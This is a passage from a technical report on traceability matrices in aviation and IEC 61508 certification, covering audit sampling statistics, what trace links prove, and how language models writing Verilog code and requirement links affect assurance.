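FAA staff can carry out a review at the developer's site or from their own desks, and they can delegate either to a designated engineering representative (DER). For an on-site software review, the FAA's 2011 order calls for at least one team member who knows software engineering, configuration management and quality assurance, and one who knows the system requirements and safety assessment. The team leader contacts the applicant at least six weeks before the visit and confirms the details in writing at least four weeks before. Team members should receive the plans at least 10 working days before the visit.

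The FAA's 2017 hardware order, now cancelled, adds that the applicant should have a baseline, configuration management and problem reporting in place before any review. Otherwise the reviewers could approve matrix links between items that someone is still changing.

Afterwards, the review team records every item and version it examined and sorts its criticisms into findings and observations. A finding means the applicant has failed to show compliance with an objective. An observation is a suggestion for improving the process, and the applicant can obtain approval without acting on it. Reviewers could record one false link as an observation if they consider it a slip, or as a finding if they consider it evidence that the applicant's reviews do not work.

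### Following a thread

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) call sampling the "primary means" of assessing compliance. Their first example is a thread that runs from a system requirement through the software requirements, design, source code and object code to the tests and their results. A hardware thread has the netlist and programming file in place of object code.

For the heater controller, a reviewer might start with SYS-8, which requires the heater to stay off during reset or when the sensor has failed:

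1. The reviewer opens OT-3 and OT-4, the two requirements under SYS-8, and checks that together they cover all of it.
2. OT-4 leads to block B3. The reviewer reads the line and confirms that a sensor fault causes a trip, then reads on to B4 and B5 to see that a trip turns the heater off.
3. OT-4 also leads to test T4. The reviewer checks that the tank is cool during the test, because otherwise a high temperature could have caused the trip.
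4. T4 leads to a log file with a pass. The reviewer checks that the test ran on revision 14 and that the configuration index lists the same revision.
5. The reviewer then picks a block from the source file and works back to a requirement.

Checking that every cell in the row is filled takes seconds, and a script could do it. The second step takes most of the effort and is the one that can expose a false link. The last step can expose the debug override in B6, which the forward matrix does not list.

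To make reviews more consistent, the FAA wrote job aids that list activities for each stage and questions for the reviewer to ask. It first released the software job aid in 1998, according to the *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004), a draft that is not FAA policy. A similar job aid covered hardware, but the FAA removed references to it from the hardware order in 2017.

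The handbook adds questions in the same format for object-oriented software. At SOI #2, the reviewer asks how the team creates and maintains links between requirements, design, code and tests, and whether the tools can trace across the whole life cycle. The reviewer also asks whether the approach ensures that every requirement is verified, exposes unintended code and makes derived requirements visible.

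One concern in the handbook is that a reviewer might not be able to see a required behaviour in any single view, because requirements usually describe functions but object-oriented code is divided into objects. The concern applies equally to Verilog, where a behaviour can be spread over several blocks that run at once. A reviewer could reasonably ask how the matrix deals with this, and it would not be enough to show that each block has a link.

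### How closely the authority looks

How much attention a project receives depends partly on its DAL. The FAA's 2024 hardware order includes example worksheets. One starts with medium or high FAA involvement at DAL A and B, low or medium at C, and low at D. Another scores the project out of 207 points on 24 criteria, such as the applicant's experience, its past problems and the designees' workload. A higher score means less involvement. A project drops from high to medium involvement if it scores above 130 at DAL A or above 80 at DAL B.

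Using a language model would barely affect this score. The most relevant criteria are the novelty of the design and technology, worth up to 10 points, and the use of alternative methods, worth up to 6. An applicant who lost all 16 points but earned every other point would still score 191.

The FAA's 2011 software order had a rule for projects that might need new policy, such as those using unusual tools. The FAA's involvement in these projects was typically high at levels A and B, and at least medium at C and D, whatever the score. The 2024 hardware order has no such rule, though its worksheets are optional and the authority can consider other factors. An applicant using a language model should therefore tell the authority, and should not treat a good score as permission to use it.

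### Assessment under IEC 61508

For IEC 61508, CASS (2024), a conformity assessment scheme, has a software template with the checks arranged as numbered targets of evaluation (TOEs). The numbers run from 0 to 46, with two unused. For each target, the assessor records the supporting documents and comments on how they show compliance, with references to the relevant sections. A bare tick is therefore not enough. Several targets bear on the matrix:

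| Target | What the assessor looks for | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| TOE 2 | Each change to a controlled item traces to a change request | All |
| TOE 4 | A representative sample of software safety requirements comes from the relevant system requirements | All |
| TOE 6 | Each requirement has a unique identifier and a link to the system requirements, and later changes to the baseline trace to change requests | All |
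| TOE 27 | Someone has reviewed all the code against the design and recorded the review | All |
| TOE 28 | Module tests trace forward from the design specification | 3 and 4 |
| TOE 37 | Each impact analysis traces to a bug report or change request, and identifies the code and documents to change | All |
| TOE 41 | The software requirements cover every system safety requirement that concerns software | All |
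| TOE 45 | The source code covers every safety requirement in the module design | All |

None of the standard's traceability tables lists links to or from source code, a gap that TOE 45 partly fills. The template does not require a matrix that traces to the code, but a developer who has one can use it as evidence for TOE 45. An FPGA team can use these checks, like the rest of Part 3's tracing scheme, if its assessor agrees.

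TOE 6 also tells the assessor to look for signs that the developers struggled to write a requirement, such as many versions or changes concentrated in one area, and to investigate further when they appear. If a model drafted the requirement in one attempt, the revision history would contain no such signs, even if the requirement was just as hard to get right.

Under TOE 4, the assessor also checks that the sampled requirements are precise, unambiguous and a suitable basis for verification. CASS advises focusing the sample on requirements that are difficult or often cause problems, such as changed requirements, timing and concurrency, interfaces, mathematical algorithms and complex logic. If the assessor finds difficulties in one of these areas, they should sample more requirements.

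From SIL 3, the developer needs stronger evidence that nothing is missing. CASS suggests, among other things, a checklist in which the developer can justify every point as part of complete coverage of the system safety requirements. The requirements must also map to a complete set of traceable verification and validation measures. At SIL 4, the developer must also specify the safety function with a formal method. From SIL 2, module tests must cover every statement, and from SIL 3, every branch. At SIL 4, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the decision's outcome.

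### Who is independent of whom

Aviation and IEC 61508 both require independence, but in aviation much of it comes from within the project. At DAL A and B, someone other than the designer has to verify the hardware, and Reeve notes that the names on the review records are the evidence of this. A checklist without names could therefore lead to a finding even if an independent engineer did the review.

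DO-178C specifies for each objective whether the check must be independent. The objectives for tracing requirements to each other and to code do not require independence at any level. But at levels A and B, someone independent has to check that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. An engineer can therefore approve their own trace links, as long as somebody else checks the code against the requirements.

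The FAA notes that a DER, though an external reviewer, works directly with or for the software developer. Some criteria in the 2024 worksheet account for this by lowering the score when a designee has little autonomy or independence, which can increase the FAA's own involvement.

IEC 61508 requires more independent assessors at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Part 1 sets the minimum as an independent person for SIL 1, an independent person or department for SIL 2, an independent department or organisation for SIL 3, and an independent organisation for SIL 4. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, novelty and complexity are reasons to choose the more independent option, so a developer using a language model at SIL 3 will probably need an independent organisation.

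CASS assessors also look for independence within the project. If the software developer wrote the safety requirements, suitable peers must review them. For code review, the most rigorous option in the template is a formal inspection in which the author may give only an introductory briefing. This prevents the author from explaining away a problem, but it also gives the inspectors less information about what the code is for.

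### What reviewers find

*Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability to relevant guidelines* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2015) compares the links in real projects with the guidelines that applied to them. The method parses a guideline to extract the required types of item and the links prescribed between them, then checks a project's data for missing paths, redundant or inconsistent data, and other problems. None of the seven safety-critical software systems evaluated fully conformed to its guideline.

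Seven systems are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, and a project could fail to conform because of a few missing links. But the result gives reason to doubt that a matrix is complete just because professionals produced it. Any false links would be additional errors, because a link between the wrong two items still fills the place where the guideline prescribes one.

A requirement without code is the easiest problem to find because it leaves an empty cell in the matrix. The reviewer still has to ask whether the team forgot to write the code or only forgot to link it. Code without a requirement, like B6, is harder to find because it leaves no empty cell.

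Some teams avoid empty cells by linking nearly every block to nearly every requirement. If the heater team linked all six blocks to all five requirements, the matrix would have 30 links instead of seven, and B6 would have five parents. A reviewer would then find no orphans by tracing in either direction. The matrix would also be useless for managing changes, since a change to any requirement would trace to every block. To detect this, a reviewer can count the links per block and ask the team to explain the blocks with the most.

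Many teams also build the matrix too late. Reeve often sees teams give it no thought until an SOI audit, then generate it after the fact. *Who Has to Comply with DO-254?*, from ACS, which sells certification templates, lists the same habit among the most common DO-254 mistakes. A late matrix may be accurate, but it can't help the team find missing code or unvalidated derived requirements while they are still easy to fix. The version history can reveal a late matrix, for example if every link dates from the week before the audit, or if none of the earlier design reviews mentions a version of the matrix. Language models make late matrices much easier to produce, so reviewers will probably see more of them, and they will look tidier.

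A stale link is one that was right for an earlier version. Suppose the heater team lowers the trip temperature to 115 °C and updates the code but forgets to update T1. The matrix still shows T1 as a pass, from revision 14. T1 would fail on the new code, because the 119 °C sample that used to reset the count is now treated as hot. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the versions at both ends of the link with the version in the test log.

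Even when the links are right, the team may be unable to produce the evidence behind them. Reeve describes an SOI #3 audit of a company that had documented its test environment but was confused about which files to pull and where the evidence was. If it had tested the wrong versions, it could have had to rerun all the tests, which can take weeks. Reeve suggested indexing all the verification files and rehearsing internally before the next audit. Reeve also warns against leaving records inside a tool that the auditor cannot open. The applicant must be able to recover them for as long as the product flies, possibly 20 years or more, and the tool may not last that long.

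### How much a clean sample proves

Under the FAA's definition, a sample should be representative and is used to determine whether all the data produced so far complies. Neither the FAA's definition nor CASS's template gives a sample size, so the reviewer has to choose one.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the links is false, and the reviewer picks *n* links at random from a large matrix. The chance that all of them are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one false link is:

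1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of the links are false and the reviewer picks 50, this comes to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. More than a third of such audits would therefore draw no false links at all. The table shows the chance for other rates and sample sizes:

| False links in the matrix | 10 links | 50 links | 150 links | 300 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
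| 1% | 10% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

If 1% of the links in a matrix were false, a random sample of 300 would contain no false links only about 5% of the time. An assessor who finds none in such a sample can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no false links, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. For a sample of 50, the limit is about 6%, which would still allow more than 100 false links in a matrix of 2,000.

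These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false link in the sample. If they recognise only 70% of them, the chance of catching one in the first example falls from 64% to 51%, and the limit based on 300 clean links rises from 1% to 1.4%. A link with a fluent but wrong explanation would probably be harder to recognise as false than one an engineer mistyped.

The figures also assume that the reviewer draws each link separately from the whole matrix. But a reviewer who follows threads will often pick a few modules and read many links in each, since it takes time to understand a module. This works reasonably well unless the false links cluster. A model's false links may cluster because it can repeat the same error in every similar case. For example, a model that relied too heavily on signal names could mislink a whole module that used those names in an unusual way.

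A matrix might have 2,000 links, 20 for each of 100 modules, with 40 false links (2%) that fill two modules completely. A reviewer who picks five modules at random and reads 10 links in each has only about a 10% chance of finding a false link, even though the sample contains 50 links. If a reviewer read all 300 links in 15 modules and found nothing wrong, the result would still be consistent with as many as 16 bad modules. The upper limit on the error rate would therefore be about 16%, rather than the 1% expected if the 300 links had been sampled independently.

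Drawing single links at random from the whole matrix removes this problem, but the reviewer's own mistakes can also cluster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the reviewer finds the model's typical error convincing and accepts it every time. The chance of catching the error then can't exceed 50%, no matter how many links they read, so the table's 99.8% for 300 links would fall to about 50%.

Spreading the sample across modules helps with the first problem. In the same matrix, sampling one link from each of 50 modules would raise the chance of drawing a false one from 10% to about 75%, and sampling one from every module would make it certain. The reviewer can then take a second sample from the difficult areas that CASS lists. The reviewer should record the two samples separately, because the second is more likely to contain mistakes but can't be used to estimate the error rate for the whole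 matrix.

If a reviewer finds a false link that a model wrote, they should ask what caused it and have the team search for other links with the same cause, because correcting only the link in the sample would leave any others in place.

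## What a trace link proves, and how much depends on who made it

An auditor who accepts a trace link agrees that, for example, block B4 implements requirement OT-2. The standards leave much unspecified about how such a link supports the conclusion that the heater controller is safe. A team needs to understand this before it can tell what it loses by letting a language model make the link instead of an engineer.

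### The argument implied by DO-178C

An assurance case is a written argument that a system has a desired property, such as safety. It has a conclusion, the premises that support it, and a warrant, which explains why the premises are enough. DO-178C lists objectives without setting out such an argument, so Holloway and Graydon reconstructed one from the standard and its supporting documents.

At level D, the top conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This rests on the premises that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the executable program correctly refines the high-level requirements. To pass, the high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and be accurate and consistent. Compliance and traceability are separate premises, so a requirement for the heater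 to trip after five hot samples could trace to SYS-7 and still fail to comply with it.

Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why compliance, accuracy and traceability are enough together, so they simply asserted this in their warrant, as they had to do in many other places. They report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why. An applicant who wants to replace an engineer's links with a model's has to show that the new links serve the same purpose, but the standard doesn't spell out what that purpose is.

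In the reconstruction, the low-level requirements and the source code enter at level C. They belong to a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the main one. On this reading, a false link from B4 to OT-2 would weaken the grounds for believing the main conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true because the program might still meet all its requirements.

The argument also depends on people working outside DO-178C to make sure the requirements include everything needed for safety. If the requirements are incomplete, software can meet all of them and still be unsafe. Even a perfect matrix would not reveal that the heater's requirements omit a reset at 130 °C.

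In a talk on *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway (2015) warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. A matrix makes this mistake easy because it can supply thousands of pieces of evidence without any argument.

### Four jobs for a trace link

Teams use trace links for four purposes, each of which depends on a different assumption: to show that every requirement is implemented, to show that the code contains nothing unrequested, to direct reviewers and testers to the right code, and to find what a change affects.

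OT-2 links to B4 and B5, but this means the device implements OT-2 only if B4 and B5 together do everything OT-2 requires. The reader can use the links to find which code to compare with the requirement, but the evidence comes from making that comparison and running T2. An empty cell is more informative than a full one, because it always indicates something the team has to fix.

Showing that the device contains nothing unrequested is much harder. The list of blocks has to be complete, every link has to be true, and no block can do anything beyond its requirements. The tests may not expose a violation of these conditions. If B4 failed to hold the heater off after a trip, T2 would fail. But if someone linked the debug override in B6 to OT-3, every test would still pass, and only condition coverage would expose the override.

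Overarching Properties, a newer approach to certification, makes the role of links in finding unrequested functions more explicit. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a project on designing software for certification, summarises the approach's three properties. Developers have to accurately capture the system's intent, show that the design is correct with respect to that intent, and show that any function they cannot trace to the intent does not affect safety. An orphan such as B6 would therefore need its own safety argument, but a false link to OT-3 would take it off the list of functions that need one.

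Directing people to the right code is less demanding. A reviewer who starts from OT-4 opens B3 because the matrix lists it. This works if the list includes the code that matters and is short enough to read. A false link does little harm. The reviewer opens the wrong block, sees that it has nothing to do with sensor faults, and moves on. A missing link is worse because the reviewer may never open the right block. Testers can use the same links, but they should write each test from the requirement. If a tester worked out the expected result of T1 by reading B2, any mistake in B2 would end up in the test.

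The last use is finding what a change affects. When the customer lowers the trip temperature, the team can use the matrix to find B2, B3 and T1. This saves time only if the team can also conclude that everything else is unaffected, which requires the links to be complete and up to date. The heater's matrix is incomplete by design, because it leaves out dependencies through shared signals.

To be sure that no link is missing, someone would have to consider every pair of requirement and block, not just the recorded links. The heater has 30 such pairs, while a design with 500 requirements and 1,000 blocks has 500,000.

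### Evidence that tracing helps

Software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether the standards for that software "work". There is some direct evidence on traceability, mostly about using trace links to find and change code.

Mäder (2015), in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*, summarises a controlled experiment he ran with Alexander Egyed. They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two software projects that other developers had written, and provided trace links for half of the tasks. With links, participants were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions than without them. They sketched their solutions on paper because the researchers wanted to measure problem-solving, not programming skill.

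These large effects support using links to direct people to code and to plan changes. The experiment did not test whether a full matrix shows that a product is correct or free of unrequested functions. It also compared having links with having none, so it can't show how people perform when some links are false. Someone who trusts a false link could do worse than someone who has to search the code.

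Mäder also describes a follow-up study with Patrick Rempel on medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a given development activity, such as implementing a requirement, and compared this with the number of defects. Components with more complete traceability had significantly fewer defects.

This study was observational, so the links may not be the cause. Teams that keep good links may also review and test more carefully, and a simple component is easier both to trace and to get right. Even if traceability does reduce defects, the benefit might come from the thinking engineers do when they make a link. In that case, a team that had a model fill in the links afterwards would raise its completeness score without reducing its defects.

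Both studies were about software, and Mäder worked on both. Another group could usefully repeat the experiment with Verilog and a known share of false links.

### Records of intent and clerical links

An engineer's link can record intent. The engineer who wrote B5 included `~reset` because OT-3 requires the heater to stay off during reset, and recorded the link at the time. They had read the requirement and were competent to judge whether the code met it. A reviewer can question them later, and their employer can hold them accountable for the answer.

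But a link can also come from clerical work. In the week before an audit, a contractor who has never worked on the heater might search the Verilog for signal names that resemble words in the requirements and link the matches. The contractor's links would look exactly like the designer's in the matrix.

Clerical links are probably common, given how often teams build the matrix late. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, writes that people also make traceability mistakes that often go undetected. Rempel cites an analysis of the traceability data that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. Almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing and redundant links, which made it very difficult to understand why individual links were made.

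*When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) reports on a collaboration between the Blekinge Institute of Technology and a large telecommunications company that turned out to lack even basic links between requirements and tests.

A model's links should therefore be compared with the links the team would otherwise have produced, not only with those of a careful designer. A team that would have hired the contractor loses very little testimony by using a model.

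### The case for ignoring who made the link

The trace link "B4 implements OT-2" is a statement about a circuit and a requirement, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the designer, the contractor or a model made it. If reviewers can check the link, they don't need to know who made it.

Shankar and colleagues propose a test for assurance cases that fits this view. A case is strong if a sceptical reviewer can easily find any flaws by examining the individual steps. If the reviewer finds none, the authority can certify the software with confidence. By this test, a reviewer who has to ask who made a link would be making up for a step that is too hard to check.

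DO-178C offers some support too. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that it does not fix the order in which developers produce documents and code. They advise against writing all the links at the end, but a team could do so as long as it can justify the final state of the product. Holloway and Graydon left almost all development activities out of their reconstruction because DO-178C allows applicants to propose alternatives. If applicants can negotiate how they make links, a rule that a human must make them would need its own justification.

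The usual objection to neural networks in aircraft also doesn't apply to a model that writes Verilog, because the aircraft carries only the circuit, not the model. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that developers can't trace a network's learned weights to requirements, because people can't read the weights. An engineer can read the Verilog that describes the circuit and compare it with the requirements.

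The weakness of this case is that it assumes near-perfect checking. Suppose that a share *e* of an author's links is false and that a reviewer catches a share *c* of the false ones without ever rejecting a true one. The share of false links among those that pass is then:

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)]

If the reviewer catches 70% of false links, an author with a 2% error rate leaves about 0.6% false links in the matrix after review, and an author with a 10% error rate leaves about 3.2%. Two matrices that have passed the same review can therefore differ fivefold in their share of false links because of who wrote them. The gap disappears only if the reviewer catches every false link, and it grows if the less reliable author's mistakes are also more convincing.

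External auditors rely even more on whoever made the links. An auditor who reads 300 of 2,000 links has to accept the other 1,700 based on what the sample suggests about the process that produced all the links.

A defender of this view could reply that a model's error rate is easier to measure than an engineer's. A team can run a model on thousands of links whose correct answers the team already knows, while few engineers make enough links for a comparable test. This is a good reply for links of the same kind as those in the test, but a defender who makes it concedes that the reliability of a link's author matters.

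### The case for treating a link as testimony

People often believe a statement partly because the person making it was in a position to know. The designer of B2 knows that the team read requirement SYS-7 as meaning three consecutive samples, and knows why the team rejected the other reading. A reviewer who has only the requirement and the Verilog may not be able to work this out.

The best-known evidence that engineers depend on such knowledge comes from Gotel and Finkelstein's *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), a year-long study of more than 100 practitioners that used focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation. The problem practitioners mentioned most often was being unable to find and reach the people behind a requirement. They looked for someone to ask when the written record fell short, and even when it was good, they found it useful and often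 essential to talk to the people involved.

The practitioners also thought that listing contributors in a field of the document was not enough, because responsibilities changed and people moved on. An "author" column in the matrix would have the same limitation, because the reviewer still has to be able to reach the person who made the link and get a useful answer.

Gotel and Finkelstein were mainly concerned with where requirements come from, so applying their findings to code links is an extrapolation. They traced most of the reported problems to the period before a requirement enters the specification. They attributed problems with later links to informal development methods, and expected those problems to disappear if tools could formally transform a specification into a program and repeat the transformation after each change. A language model also turns requirements into code automatically,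 but nothing guarantees that the code preserves their meaning, and the model may produce different code the next time. The team therefore still needs the designer's testimony, which a formal transformation would have made unnecessary.

DO-178C lets engineers approve their own trace links, so a link can rest on its author's word. At level C, the same engineer may also write the code and verify that it complies with the requirements. Much then depends on that engineer's competence and honesty. If a model took over all three tasks, no person would have compared the requirement with the code.

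Making links can also benefit the people who make them. *On the need and value of trace link recovery in Model-Driven development* (van Oosten, 2023) reports that the experts consulted were hesitant about producing links without the developers, because developers become aware of the links by taking part. Aravantinos and Diehl similarly argue that writing a trace at least makes people think about why the code is justified. An engineer who tries to find a parent for B6 and can't has discovered the debug override. A model could produce a completed matrix without anyone having to look for that parent.

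But testimony has well-known faults, since designers forget, leave the company and defend their own work. An engineer who misread OT-1 while writing B2 will probably misread it the same way while making the link, and will sincerely vouch for both. The engineer can also record anything they know about the design as a derived requirement or a note on the link, which a reviewer can check after the engineer has gone. Gotel and Finkelstein would only partly agree. They argue that projects need both what people write down at the time and what they can explain later, since nobody can predict every question.

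A model can also explain a link when asked, but the explanation may not reflect how it produced the code. A company can't hold a model responsible the way it can discipline or retrain an engineer. The company remains accountable for the link, so it needs a person with enough evidence to sign for it.

If a competent reviewer has compared all of B4 with OT-2 and T2 passes, it makes little difference who proposed the link. The author matters much more for links that nobody has examined, and most for links that may be missing. A reviewer can compare B4 with OT-2 in a few minutes, but only someone who knows the design well is likely to notice that a change to the reset logic will also affect the count of hot samples.

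### Which premises fail when the author is a model

The effect of using an unverified model depends on whether it writes the code, the links or both. A link is not a record of intent in any of these cases, because no engineer has both designed the block and linked it to a requirement.

In the table, a premise "fails" if nothing supports it until someone does further checking. It may still turn out to be true.

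| Job and the premise it needs | Model writes the code, engineer writes the links | Engineer writes the code, model writes the links | Model writes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that every requirement is implemented: the linked code does all that the requirement demands | Holds if the engineer read the code and did not rely on its comments | Fails for the link alone, but the designer can confirm it | Fails, because no person has compared the requirement with the code |
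| Show that nothing unrequested is present: every function of every block has a genuine parent | Weak, because the engineer may overlook an extra function inside a block that has a valid link | Fails if the model finds a parent for every block, though the designer may recognise the extras | Fails, because the model can add a function and also supply a parent for it |
| Direct reviewers and testers: the linked blocks include the code that matters | Holds if the engineer understood the code | Mostly holds, since false links cost only time, but missing links can hide code | Holds for finding code to read, but may lead reviewers past code that the model overlooked |
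| Find what a change affects: no affected item is missing and the links are current | Weak, because no person designed the dependencies between blocks | Fails for the matrix alone, but the designer may know the missing dependencies | Fails, and the team has no designer to ask |

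## Having the model cite requirements as it writes the code

A model can record trace links while it writes the code, so nobody has to add them later. How useful these links are depends on whether they expose the kinds of mistakes models make.

### How often model-written hardware code is wrong

Current models get most small designs right. In *BEHAVE*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) let models write, test and revise each design for up to 60 turns, then compared the final version with a hidden reference. The table shows the percentage of designs that passed. The first three benchmarks are older and public, and BEHAVE-Eval is a set of 60 harder tasks that the researchers built.

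| Model | VerilogEval | RTLLM | CVDP (code from a specification) | BEHAVE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.4% | 98.0% | 95.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.3% | 84.0% | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 90.0% | 81.7% | 55.0% |

On the harder tasks, even the best of these models got more than one design in ten wrong. The strongest models available now would probably do better. Wu and colleagues ran two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, only to explore trade-offs between chip area and speed, and both produced correct designs.

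A design can also pass its tests and still be wrong. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model proposes hardware code and a separate program runs the benchmark's official tests, keeping a change only if the results improve. With Kimi K3 as the model, the system solved 89 of 92 CVDP tasks in its best runs. The researchers then checked 448 designs from these and other CVDP tasks, all of which had passed the official tests, and found that at least 31 (about 7%) were functionally wrong. The true number could be higher, because only 216 of the designs could be compared with a reference design or a second solution.

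The results were worse for bug fixes in existing public designs, which are closer to ordinary engineering work. Of the 46 fixes that the researchers could compare with the original file, 13 were wrong, although one of these only affected performance. One network receiver still flagged every valid packet as an error after the fix. In another case, a processor core stopped with an error on certain memory writes, depending on one bit of the address offset.

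These designs passed because the tests were weak. When Wang and colleagues made small changes that altered how a design behaved, the CVDP tests rejected only 74% of the altered versions. Six of the test programs, including one that compared its own model with itself, could never report a failure. A "Pass" in the results column of a traceability matrix may therefore be very weak evidence if nobody has checked the test.

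### The typical faults

A team doesn't need a traceability matrix to find faults that stop the build, because the tools report them. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026), for example, classified 195 synthesis failures from a comparison of 32 models.

Most of the remaining faults compile cleanly. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single attempts, without tools or feedback. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 90.8% of its attempts, and about 70% of its failures compiled but behaved wrongly. On sequential logic, such as edge detectors and clock dividers, it passed only 71.7% of attempts.

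Liu and colleagues also further trained one open model on hardware code. The share of attempts that failed to compile fell from 22.3% to 11.6%, but the share that compiled but failed the tests rose from 13.1% to 16.6%. A larger share of the remaining errors were therefore ones that an engineer can find only by comparing the code's behaviour with the requirement.

Reset behaviour is a common problem. A reset can take effect at the next clock tick (synchronous) or immediately (asynchronous). *CktFormalizer* (2026) describes a request for eight registers with an asynchronous reset. The resulting design failed simulation on its reset timing but went through synthesis and layout without an error. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), which introduced the CVDP benchmark, also lists faulty reset handling among the failures on debugging tasks. *VHDLSuite* (2026) found enough such errors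 in VHDL to include sequential logic and initialisation among its six failure categories.

The most detailed study of causes comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*, who sorted 306 faulty designs by hand. Roughly one in seven came from a poor grasp of Verilog. Most of the others came from misreading the specification, often because the model misunderstood a circuit concept. Four of the five models are now old, so the proportions may have changed, but the examples show what a reviewer might face:

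- A circuit had to record when an input fell from 1 to 0. The model cleared its record of the previous input during reset, so the circuit could miss a fall immediately afterwards.
- A serial receiver had to have a synchronous reset and accept the lowest bit first. The model wrote an asynchronous reset, shifted the bits in the wrong direction and left out the handling of a missing stop bit.
- A specification asked for any change in a signal at one point and only for rising changes at another. The model chose one reading and the reference solution used the other.

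All five models had trouble with state machines, which step through a fixed set of states. *LLM-FSM* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on state machines and found an average pass rate of 41.1%. Those models are also out of date.

Benchmarks reveal little about unrequested functions such as the heater's debug override, because they score a design by its outputs during the tests.

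In the heater, a model could make B2 count only samples above 120 °C, or make B4 clear the trip at the wrong moment. Both blocks belong in the design, so the model would reasonably link B2 to OT-1 and B4 to OT-2. An engineer would choose the same identifiers, but the links would be false because the code is wrong.

### Tagging each line with a requirement

The simplest way to record links at creation is to have the model put them in comments. Panda (2026), in *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, tested a method of this kind called traceSDD. Every requirement has an identifier with three levels, such as REQ-003.1.2, and the model must cite one on every non-trivial line of code. A script then collects the identifiers in the code and subtracts the ones in the specification:

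orphans = identifiers cited in the code − identifiers in the specification

A team can subtract the list of existing requirements from the list of requirements the code cites. Any citation left over is an orphan, because it refers to a requirement that does not exist. Subtracting the cited requirements from the existing ones gives the requirements that no line cites.

The script only searches text, so it would work for Verilog and VHDL without changes. A second script could build the matrix from the tags, leaving the team with only one set of links to maintain.

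However, the model must make many small decisions about which requirement to cite. In B4, the line `if (reset)` clears the trip, which OT-2 allows, but an engineer could also argue for citing OT-3 because it concerns reset. If the team doesn't settle these questions in advance, two runs of the same model may produce different matrices for identical circuits.

### Turning requirements into program elements

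A comment can contain a misspelled or outdated identifier, and the compiler will ignore it. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, proposes links that the compiler does check. The method works in four steps:

1. A generator reads the requirements from the team's requirements management tool.
2. It creates one named program element, called a Traceable, for each requirement. The element carries the requirement's title and status.
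3. The team reviews the generated file and commits it alongside the rest of the code.
4. Developers, or a model, refer to these elements in the code and tests. The compiler rejects any reference to an element that does not exist.

If someone withdraws a requirement, the generator marks its element as deprecated, and the compiler warns about every place that still refers to it. After a grace period, the generator deletes the element, and the build fails if any references remain.

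The method can also flag links that may be stale. In Schlathölter's example, a requirement to check a sensor's range changes on 18 February to include its unit. The identifier stays the same, so the code still compiles, but someone last edited that code on 29 January. The tool compares the two dates and flags the mismatch. A similar check would catch a change to the heater's trip temperature in OT-1 that nobody had carried over to B2, unless someone had edited B2 for an unrelated reason after the change.

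Schlathölter suggests including the program elements in a model's instructions so that it has something definite to refer to. The compiler rejects a reference to a missing name but accepts code with no reference at all. Schlathölter's claim that code without a valid reference fails to build is therefore too strong, and the paper's own list of limitations contradicts it. Schlathölter also acknowledges that a developer could refer to a requirement in code that does not implement it.

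Ariadne, a working version, generates elements for Java, C and C++. Schlathölter uses it to trace its own requirements. This is a reasonable demonstration, but not a controlled test of how many traceability errors Ariadne prevents.

### What Verilog and VHDL would need

ReqToCode needs a language in which the compiler checks names. VHDL and SystemVerilog, the successor to Verilog, both qualify because they let engineers define constants in a shared package. For the heater, a generator could produce this package:

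```systemverilog
package requirements;
  localparam int OT_1  = 1;
  localparam int OT_2  = 2;
  localparam int OT_3  = 3;
  localparam int OT_4  = 4;
  localparam int OT_D1 = 5;
endpackage
```

The model would then put a reference beside each block. For B4, it would write:

```systemverilog
localparam int B4_REQ = requirements::OT_2;
```

If the generator deleted `OT_2`, this line would no longer compile. The constant is never connected to anything, so it adds no circuitry. Schlathölter's software example calls a function to record the link, but a hardware team would not want its traceability records to become gates on the chip.

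Four other things would need attention:

- Older Verilog has no packages. A shared file of macros could replace them, though less neatly.
- Verilog turns some undeclared names into one-bit wires instead of reporting an error, for example in the connections to a submodule. A reference to a deleted requirement could then compile. The team should keep references out of such places or turn this behaviour off with `default_nettype none`.
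- Neither language has a standard way to mark a constant as deprecated. The generator would have to add its own warnings, or skip that stage and let the build fail immediately.
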